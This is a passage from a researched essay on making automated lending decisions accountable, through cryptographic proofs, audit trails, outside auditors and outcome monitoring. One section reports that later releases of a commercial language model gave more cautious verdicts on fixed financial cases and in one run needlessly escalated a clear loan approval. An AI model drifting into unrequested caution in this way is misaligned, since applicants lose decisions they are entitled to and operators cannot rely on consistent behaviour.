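The type of model may be a bigger obstacle. Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Uddin and colleagues' proof software rejected a model of this kind built with XGBoost, a popular tool. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper prepared partly by JPMorgan's AI research group, presents the first zero-knowledge proof that someone trained an XGBoost model as stated, and lists credit risk among its uses. The checker must take part while the lender makes the proof, so the proof could satisfy a supervisor but not yet the general public.

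Lenders also have faster options, with weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the provider commits to the whole calculation but reveals only one path through the network. The client can check this in about 12 milliseconds, but sees some of the model's parameters. A lender could instead run the model inside a protected area of a computer chip, which certifies what program it ran. Uddin and colleagues accept that this approach is faster and simpler today. However, the examiner would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt have broken protections of this kind.

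### Checking the stated reasons against the law

A lender could apply the right rule and still give the wrong reasons in its letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) therefore checks the stated reasons. It studies CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, in which counties must send people a notice giving the legal basis for each decision.

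OpenAI's o1, a language model, translates each provision of the state's regulations into a logical rule and records its citation. It also translates the county's explanation into the same vocabulary, and the researchers add the facts of the case. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then tests the law, the facts, the explanation and the decision. If they conflict, it identifies a small set of conflicting statements and the provisions they are based on.

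In one case, San Diego County ended a single person's benefits because their monthly income of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082 limit, and the solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but left the explanation unchanged, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule.

They did the same with 50 cases from the state's appeal records, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. They report overall accuracy of 97.7%, with errors only in the student cases. The solver was less reliable at naming the right provision. It scored from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named provisions.

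The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because every faulty notice in the test contained a blatant contradiction, such as an approval justified by excess income. A real notice is more likely to misstate a limit or overlook an exception, and the researchers did not test whether the solver would detect such errors. They do make clear that a failed check means the explanation does not justify the decision, which may still be right. A notice that contains the wrong income figure can also pass the check.

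A lender could use this method for written policies, such as a debt limit. It would help little with a learned credit score, because there is no written rule to compare the score with.

### Proof that a lender followed a bad rule

The Australian welfare system applied the same income averaging to everyone, so a zero-knowledge proof would have passed for each of its mistaken debt notices. Kroll and colleagues concede that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that verified software may meet a specification that is unlawful or socially unacceptable. Uddin and colleagues warn that if a supervisor permits too large a gap between groups, the proof provides "cryptographically-verified false assurance".

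Their experiment also shows how much a result can depend on choices made before the proof. One mortgage record contained an absurd loan-to-value figure, and after they capped extreme values, the approval gap in the full test data fell from 9.1 to 6.5 percentage points. A supervisor would need to agree on how the bank cleans its data before relying on a proof of the result.

To find out whether a consistent rule harms a protected group, someone has to look at how it treats people. Kroll and colleagues doubt that testing a system from the outside is enough, and consider it the least powerful way to understand software. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) defends such audits and argues that US law allows firms to use them to detect and correct bias. In Kim's view, Kroll and colleagues misinterpret *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The employer in that Supreme Court case acted against identifiable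 people because of race, which Kim distinguishes from revising an algorithm for future decisions. If Kim is right, a lender can prove that it applied one rule to everyone and also let auditors test its effects.

The best reply to the objection is that a commitment fixes which rule is in dispute. A lender accused of marking people down for their postcode could otherwise produce a newer model that ignores postcodes. A court can open the January commitment and examine the model that refused the applicant.

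This reply is much stronger for a court or supervisor than for the public. Australian campaigners could attack income averaging only once they knew about it, and they could not have learned about it from a sealed rule. Even a court depends on the lender still having the model, the data and the opening keys when the complaint arrives. Kroll and colleagues suggest that if a lender cannot open its own commitment, the authorities could punish it and assume the worst about the contents.

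## The case for audit trails: a record of how each decision was made

The employee who confirmed a refusal may have left by the time the applicant complains. The lender can then explain the decision only from the records it kept at the time.

### Reviewing the process, including the people

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argue that explanations of a model cover too little. They treat an automated decision as a long process in which people commission the system, build the model, use its output and may later investigate what happened. They borrow from administrative law, where a court reviewing an official's decision looks at how the official reached it. They call a system "reviewable" if the people responsible keep enough records at each stage for an outsider to examine how a decision was reached.

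Suppose the hypothetical lender bought a model built for credit cards and used it for car loans. The lender could correctly tell an applicant that a short address history had counted against them, but only the records from the commissioning stage would show that nobody had tested the model on car loans. Or suppose a clerk dismissed a warning that the birth date on a credit file did not match the applicant's, and a stranger's debt reached the model as a result. No explanation of the model would include the clerk's decision.

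Michael Hsu, who led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, until early 2025, argued that year that banks need enough observability to diagnose and fix failures, but don't need insight into a model's internals. A bank can meet this standard even with a model that nobody can interpret. If the lender's refusal rate jumped overnight from 40% to 55%, the lender might learn from a good log that a data vendor had started sending monthly incomes instead of annual ones. It could then repair the feed, find everyone it had wrongly refused and reconsider their applications.

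Observability is less useful when the fault is in what the model learned. If the model lowers applicants' scores because of their postcode, the log will contain the postcode and the refusal, but somebody still has to run tests to find out whether one led to the other.

### What to write down

For a simple scoring model, an entry can be short. An agent needs a longer one, because it may look up documents and use other software before it decides. A usable entry holds:

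- the time of each step, and an identifier that ties the steps to one application
- the inputs as the system received them, including the credit file as it stood that day
- the exact version of the model, with its instructions and settings
- the text of any documents the system retrieved, since a link may later lead to something else
- each call to another tool, with the request and the reply
- the output, and any human override, with the person's name and reason

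Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, would also record the management decisions around the system. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must find out which version was answering customers at the time, who had approved it, and whether anyone had since applied an emergency fix. They observe that many firms have this information scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. They propose putting approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, in the same time-ordered record as the technical events, and they supply open-source software for doing so. The proposal is a design illustrated with invented incidents, so it does not show how much faster or better a bank's investigations would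 become.

### Exposing a later change

A log is weak evidence if the firm that wrote it can secretly edit it. Chained hashes make edits detectable. A hash function turns text into a short fingerprint, and in a chained log the program computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

A toy version calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new applicant's credit score, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. In this example, a lender with a cutoff of 620 wrongly refused the first applicant, who scored 641. Someone later changes the recorded score to 611 so that the refusal looks correct.

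| Applicant | Score as first logged | Fingerprint | Score after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 641 | 641 | 611 | 611 |
| Second | 702 | 633 | 702 | 700 |
| Third | 588 | 271 | 588 | 354 |

The check then works as follows:

1. At the end of the day, before anyone edits anything, the lender sends the last fingerprint, 271, to its supervisor.
2. Months later, an examiner takes the lender's log and recomputes the chain from the first entry.
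3. The examiner gets 354. It does not match 271, so somebody has changed the log.

If the editor left the old fingerprints in place, the examiner can see that the problem starts at the first entry. If the editor recomputed them all, the examiner would know only that something had changed that day. Without the supervisor's copy of the original fingerprint, the examiner would not detect the change at all. Under the toy rule, anyone could find a different entry with the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which were designed to make this infeasible.

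The chain cannot reveal an entry that the lender never made. If a fourth person applied and the program logged nothing, the three fingerprints would still agree. To find the omission, someone would have to compare the log with a separate source, such as the application forms or the refusal letters, which is ordinary work for an outside auditor. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it.

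### The Post Office and its own records

British courts have relied on the records of a faulty system, with terrible results. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held them liable, demanded repayment, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

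In December 2019, in a civil case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

Horizon kept an audit trail. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office fraud analyst, examined a telephone bill payment that had vanished from the accounts of a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The data she first saw attributed the reversal to the subpostmaster, who denied making it. Horizon had in fact reversed the payment automatically after a lost connection. A hash chain would have protected that entry from later editing, but the entry would still have wrongly named the subpostmaster.

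A log that separated the subpostmaster's actions from the system's own and from those of Fujitsu's support staff would have helped more, because it would have answered the question at Lepton. Fujitsu also kept records of known errors, but defendants did not get to use them at trial. The Post Office made the accusations, and it and Fujitsu controlled the evidence about whether they were sound. An applicant who disputes a lender's log also depends on evidence the other side controls, though with less at stake.

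The law made this imbalance worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it on the Law Commission's recommendation, with effect from 2000. Courts in England and Wales then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption in principle, but most of the evidence needed to do so belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

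The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists have proposed a two-stage procedure. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose material such as its records of known faults and its controls over access and changes. If this material raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the system was reliable. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption, which still stood when the call closed that April.

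### Records of decisions that nobody can repeat

An accurate log may still describe a decision that the lender can no longer reproduce. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment on real credit data in which a routine update moved a refused applicant's score by just 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce or explain the refusal. A lender with its own scoring model can prevent this by keeping the old version.

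A lender that rents a language model from another company may be unable to keep the old version. Han wrote 32 fixed cases in lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management, and ran them with unchanged instructions on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. Each release judged each case three times. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in all 32 cases, but the third and fourth each matched it in only 29 (90.6%). Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" in place of "buy". The third and fourth releases differed from the first on different sets of cases, so a bank that knew only the overall rate could not tell which past decisions to reopen.

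Three cases out of 32 show that a firm can lose the ability to repeat a decision even if it changes nothing on its own side. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen at a real bank.

Providers can also withdraw the controls needed for a rerun, such as temperature, which governs how much randomness a language model uses when it picks words. Han set the temperature to zero on a small Llama model run locally and got the same verdict every time. Without that setting, and with different random seeds, the share of runs matching the most common verdict fell to 91.2% for a single agent and 79.4% for a system of ten. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set a temperature. It still gave its usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs, but in the other run it referred a clear loan approval for review and gave a plausible reason based on a single late payment.

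The log should also record how the agents are arranged, because the arrangement can change the verdict. With the temperature at zero, a single agent and a system of ten built on the same model each gave the same verdicts on every run, yet they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. As Han went from five agents to forty, repeatability rose from 75.0% to 87.5%, but partly because the system had begun giving blanket answers. With forty agents, it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, some of which a single agent had cleared. A supervisor who checked only for repeatability would have preferred the larger system, even though it had largely stopped distinguishing between cases.

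Han concludes that a bank should reauthorise an agent whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. That seems sensible, though it would be a burden for a bank whose supplier updates often. Many lenders may also depend on the same supplier. Han found that in 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023, two systems accounted for 77.7% to 90.0% of automated assessments each year. If one of those suppliers changed its system and kept no old version, many lenders could simultaneously lose the ability to rerun past decisions, though the mortgage data do not show that this has happened.

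Exact reproduction may be too much to ask. Nobody can rerun a human loan officer's decision, and banks have long relied on the notes in the file. But a reviewer can also question the officer about those notes. An AI agent can answer questions too, but the reasoning it gives may not be the reasoning that led to its decision.

### Finding the step that mattered

Suppose one of the lender's agents retrieves a credit file, another summarises it and a third refuses the loan. The log contains every step in order, but it may still be unclear which agent decided the case.

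*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates the difficulty with a constructed chain of four steps. The second step retrieves information, and the fourth takes an action that follows that information nine times in ten. The second and fourth steps each contribute half of the outcome, and the first and third have no effect on it.

One way to measure a step's influence is to redraw its result, run everything after it afresh, and see how far the outcome moves on average. Another is to redraw the step but reuse the random numbers that the later steps drew the first time. Mahale worked out both for a typical run:

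| Step | Role | Effect with later steps run afresh | Effect with later randomness reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second | Retrieves the information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fourth | Acts on it | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first method gives the useless first step as much influence as the retrieval, because rerunning everything after the first step also redraws the retrieval. The second method corrects this, but only if the log includes the random numbers. It also fails in about one run in ten, when the fourth step goes against the retrieved information. Changing the retrieval then raises the outcome by one route and lowers it equally by the other, so the retrieval gets a score of zero even though it mattered.

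Even sound methods can identify different steps as responsible for an outcome. Mahale compared the second method with an existing rule that picks the last step with a clear effect. Over 60 runs, the existing rule selected the fourth step every time, while the new method selected the retrieval step in 52. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, since one identifies where the outcome became fixed and the other identifies whose action made the difference. For a lender, the choice of method could determine whether it blames the agent that fetched the wrong person's file or the one that refused the loan.

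Replaying a step also requires the server to give the same answer each time it receives the same input. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, because the load on the server affected the calculation.

Mahale planned an experiment on a real regulated system but had no access to one, so this work does not show how often ordinary logs point to the wrong step. The toy chain does show that a complete list of events may not identify the cause. For many complaints, though, the list is enough. An applicant who finds a stranger's credit file among the retrieved documents can ask for a new decision without measuring how much the file influenced the first one.

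### Logs under the EU's AI Act

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article lists minimum contents for the logs, including the times of each use and who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring.

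Technical standards might fill the gap. But Mahale points out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies only requires them to cover everything in Article 12, which leaves the original question unanswered. A draft standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026.

Two further articles set how long firms must keep the logs. Article 19 covers providers, the firms that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. They must keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties apply unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions instead keep the logs with the documentation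 that EU financial services law already requires.

A dispute can last much longer than six months. CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract in Austria, won her first ruling in 2019 and was still waiting for an answer from the EU's highest court in 2025. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so a general description of the system could long outlast any record of its decision about a particular person.

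Mahale also argues that the right to an explanation under Article 86 took effect about sixteen months before the duty to keep logs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) supports this. It moved Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, but left Article 86 at the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

It is less certain whether an applicant can use the right during those months, partly because the rules classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. This exemption refers to the whole regulation, so a lender with an established scoring model could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 at all. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed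 in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and that a right with a start date of 2026 must have been meant to have some effect before 2027.

Mahale goes too far in saying that nobody has a duty in the meantime to keep a record that could support an explanation. Banks already have documentation duties under financial services law, although legislators did not write them with chains of agents in mind. The GDPR right that CK relied on also applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. A lender that rejects applicants by machine alone must already be able to tell them which procedure it "actually applied", which will be hard without a record.

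## The case for accounting-style controls and outside auditors

A lender that keeps a careful log still controls most of the evidence about its own conduct, as the Post Office and Fujitsu did. Accountants, who have long dealt with this problem, assume that a firm's books may contain mistakes or lies. They therefore compare the books with records that someone else keeps, and an outsider repeats part of the comparison.

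### What accounting adds to a log

Each month, a shop compares its cash book, a log of receipts and payments, with the bank's statement. The bank keeps its record separately and has no reason to repeat the shop's mistakes. If the shop cannot explain a difference, at least one record is wrong. The employee who pays suppliers does not also check the statement, so a thief would need an accomplice. An auditor can also ask to see the source document for each entry, such as an invoice.

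Auditors set a materiality threshold, an amount below which errors are unlikely to affect anyone who relies on the accounts, and they do not try to find every error smaller than that. A common starting point for the threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit.

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States made executives responsible for their companies' financial controls. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a listed company must assess its controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Management cannot call the controls effective if it finds a "material weakness", a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error. The chief executive and the finance chief sign certifications under a separate section. At larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls, and investors who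 lose money by relying on a careless audit can sue.

Most of this has a counterpart for the hypothetical lender, which decides 50,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000 of them.

| Financial reporting | The lender's model |
|---|---|
| The cash book agrees with the bank's statement | The decision log agrees with the credit bureau's list of files the lender requested |
| Whoever pays suppliers does not check the statement | Whoever builds the model cannot approve it or edit the log |
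| Invoices and contracts | The credit file as it arrived, proof of income and the refusal letter |
| A materiality threshold | A maximum rate of wrong decisions, fixed in advance |
| Management's signed statement on its controls | A named executive's yearly statement on the controls over the model, including any serious weakness |
| An auditor whom investors can sue | An auditor who is liable to the people who rely on the report |

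If a lender's log holds 50,000 applications but the credit bureau supplied files on 50,040 applicants, the lender has to account for the other 40. Banks already have staff who challenge a model before anyone uses it. The accounting approach adds an outsider who checks their work and an executive who signs for it.

### Where the analogy breaks

Financial accounts balance, and accountants can add up errors in a single unit and compare the total with profit, but there is no agreed unit for a correct decision. If a lender wrongly approves 100 people and wrongly refuses 100 others, its approval total is exactly right, but 100 people have gone without loans they should have had. Putting a price on each refusal does not solve this, because the lender loses some interest while the applicant may lose the car they needed to get to work.

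Materiality is also harder to judge for machine decisions than for financial accounts. Investors and creditors want roughly the same thing from a set of accounts, but supervisors and applicants may disagree about which errors matter. A supervisor might reasonably ignore 20 wrong refusals out of 20,000, but the 20 applicants would not.

Two records can also agree because one was copied from the other. For example, if a credit bureau's file wrongly lists a stranger's debt under an applicant's name and the lender copies it into its log, the two records will match even though both are wrong.

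### How many files an auditor must read

An auditor will not read all 20,000 refusals, so the lender's assurance depends on a sample. If a share *p* of the refusals are wrong, a file drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* files are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor finds the error rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

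A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher error rate. An auditor who finds no errors in *n* files can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below *p*.

| Error rate to rule out | Files needed, all sound | That rate among 20,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 people |
| 1% | 299 | 200 people |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 people |

If the lender had wrongly refused 200 people, an auditor who read 59 files would still have a 55% chance of finding no wrong refusals. Finding even one increases the sample the auditor needs. To rule out an error rate of 1% after finding one wrong refusal, the auditor needs a sample of 473 files.

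The bound applies to refusals as a whole, so a fault that affects a small group can go unnoticed. If the model wrongly refused all 100 applicants from one town, a random sample of 299 would include none of them about 22% of the time. An auditor who suspects such a fault should sample that town separately. The auditor, rather than the lender, must check that the list is complete before drawing the files from it.

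The arithmetic works only if the auditor can recognise a wrong refusal, which requires something to compare it with. With the written policy and the stored model, the auditor can rerun the application, check the recorded income against a payslip and see whether the letter gives the right reasons. The auditor has to ask the creditor or the applicant whether a recorded debt belongs to someone else. No document can show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the lender never made the loan. If the objection is that the lender should not use postcodes at all, the auditor needs a legal or ethical standard that the lender's files cannot supply.

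At most, then, 299 clean files would support the statement that fewer than 1% of refusals departed from the lender's own policy.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and sex bias. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants of the tools' use.

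The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

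Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a good reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help someone sue for discrimination, while the city's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and depend on a complaint. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the published figures are what one would expect if employers were doing so.

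A larger collection of audits had less favorable results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports published by November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because an audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

The quality of the audits is more worrying. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Some audits used randomly generated scores instead of real ones, which makes results for all groups look about equal whatever the tool does. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer may post an audit with little information about its own hiring. More than half of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible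 because the law requires dividing each group's rate by the highest one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) attributes part of the difficulty to the city's rules, which leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has promised to improve, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*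 by DCI Consulting, which itself performs many of the audits the law requires.

The law led some employers to stop using the tools even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who took over.

### Wirecard

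Financial auditing standards are far older than Local Law 144, yet audits still fail. Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. It reported large sums of cash that trustees supposedly held for it in Asia. The accounting firm EY approved its financial statements for about a decade.

The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY, Wirecard's auditor, did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held money for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from the company and a trustee. The newspaper's reporters had raised doubts about Wirecard long before it collapsed, and in 2019 the German financial regulator responded with a criminal complaint against two of them. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in cash. Two banks in the Philippines said they did not hold the money and the documents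 were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

Comparing two records failed at Wirecard because both came from the company or people working with it. An auditor who checks a lender's log against the lender's own copy of the credit file takes the same risk.

In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. But at the time of those audits, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €4 million for a listed company, a tiny fraction of the missing cash. Parliament has since raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence.

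### The defenders' reply

Defenders of outside audits can argue that these cases call for stricter audits. Under Local Law 144, the employer picks and pays the auditor, decides whether the law applies and cannot fail the audit. Wirecard collapsed within days once its auditor insisted on real confirmation and refused to sign. That is a fair point, though the refusal came after about ten years of approvals.

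The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. A banking supervisor could copy the whole arrangement by assigning auditors to lenders and charging the lenders a standard fee.

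Standards are harder to supply. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that their clients did not write, but lending has no comparable rules for deciding whether a refusal was correct. A legislature or supervisor could write some of these rules, such as how a lender must verify a disputed debt, and leave others to judge whether the lending policy is fair.

Liability may be the hardest part of financial auditing to apply to machine decisions. An investor can point to a fall in the share price, but a refused applicant would have to show that a careless audit led to the refusal and then put a figure on the harm, which might be too small to justify a lawsuit. Penalties from a regulator would probably do more than lawsuits to keep auditors careful.

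### Auditors for six AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models offer a new test of outside auditing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that closely resemble those in financial reporting. Each company should have internal controls over its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

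In December the White House said the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so it relies on a company's own board to act if an auditor reports a serious weakness.

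The auditors have no common standard to apply. The companies have promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Some auditors are uneasy about the accord too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise even if one's audit was much less rigorous. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but New York's experience supports her complaint. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a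 credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

One candidate is SOC 2, an established examination in which an accountant tests a company's controls over matters such as data security. Desai points to a new service that combines it with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Even quarterly tests might miss a version, since the Claude releases in Han's experiment came out about two months apart. More generally, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

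An outside body could write the standards instead. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US brokerage industry polices itself under government supervision. The Authority can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, but the accord gives nobody such powers.

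## The case for judging by results

An auditor can confirm that a lender followed its own policy in every file without learning whether the policy works. Applicants mostly want the lender to judge them accurately and treat them as fairly as everyone else. People who favour outcome monitoring would check accuracy and fairness directly, by tracking how the decisions turn out.

### Errors that no single file reveals

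*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) covers 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without using race or sex. The researchers compared the lender's annual return on loans to different groups, reasoning that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same from each. The platform earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests it charged women too much for the risk they posed. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers seem to have had relatively favourable terms.

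Women defaulted slightly less often than the model predicted from their files, but only someone who compared thousands of loans could see that. A woman who asked why her interest rate was so high would not have found out. The lender could have given her an accurate list of factors, which would not have included her sex, and every entry in her file could have been correct.

The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a similar model from the same data. Their model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. They also considered whether the lender had deliberately sought higher returns from riskier groups, or whether some groups had shopped around more, but neither explained the gaps.

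Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* quotes the Supreme Court's description of such practices as "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Data on results can also help to prove intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

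Strict liability goes further because it applies regardless of fault. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that in product cases this puts the burden of testing on manufacturers, who have more expertise than their customers. A legislature could make lenders pay a fixed sum whenever they refuse someone because of another person's debt. The applicant would still have to show that the debt belonged to someone else and had changed the result. But nobody would need to work out whether the credit bureau, the data vendor or the lender's staff had been negligent, and the lender would have a financial reason to look for such mistakes.

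Doctors have often given more weight to a treatment's results than to an explanation of how it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone could explain its effect. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after less drastic operations. If a hospital chooses a less accurate program for reading scans because its staff can follow the reasoning, some patients' health may suffer.

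In a 2025 review of this debate, Blackman found a compelling case against medical systems that act autonomously and cannot be explained, but not against all unexplained AI in medicine. A system that automatically refuses loans is closer to the first kind. The philosopher Taylor would judge the fairness of opaque systems by their outcomes.

### Counting defaults

The hypothetical lender expected 1,200 defaults on its 30,000 loans, but even a perfect model would rarely get the number exactly right. If each loan has a 4% chance of default, independently of the others, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the expected count) is:

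√(30,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 34

The count should therefore fall between about 1,132 and 1,268 in 95% of years. A count of 1,300 is nearly three standard deviations too high. If the model were correct, a count at least that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the supervisor would have good reason to think the model had underestimated the risk. This check is a form of backtesting, which banks also apply to their trading losses.

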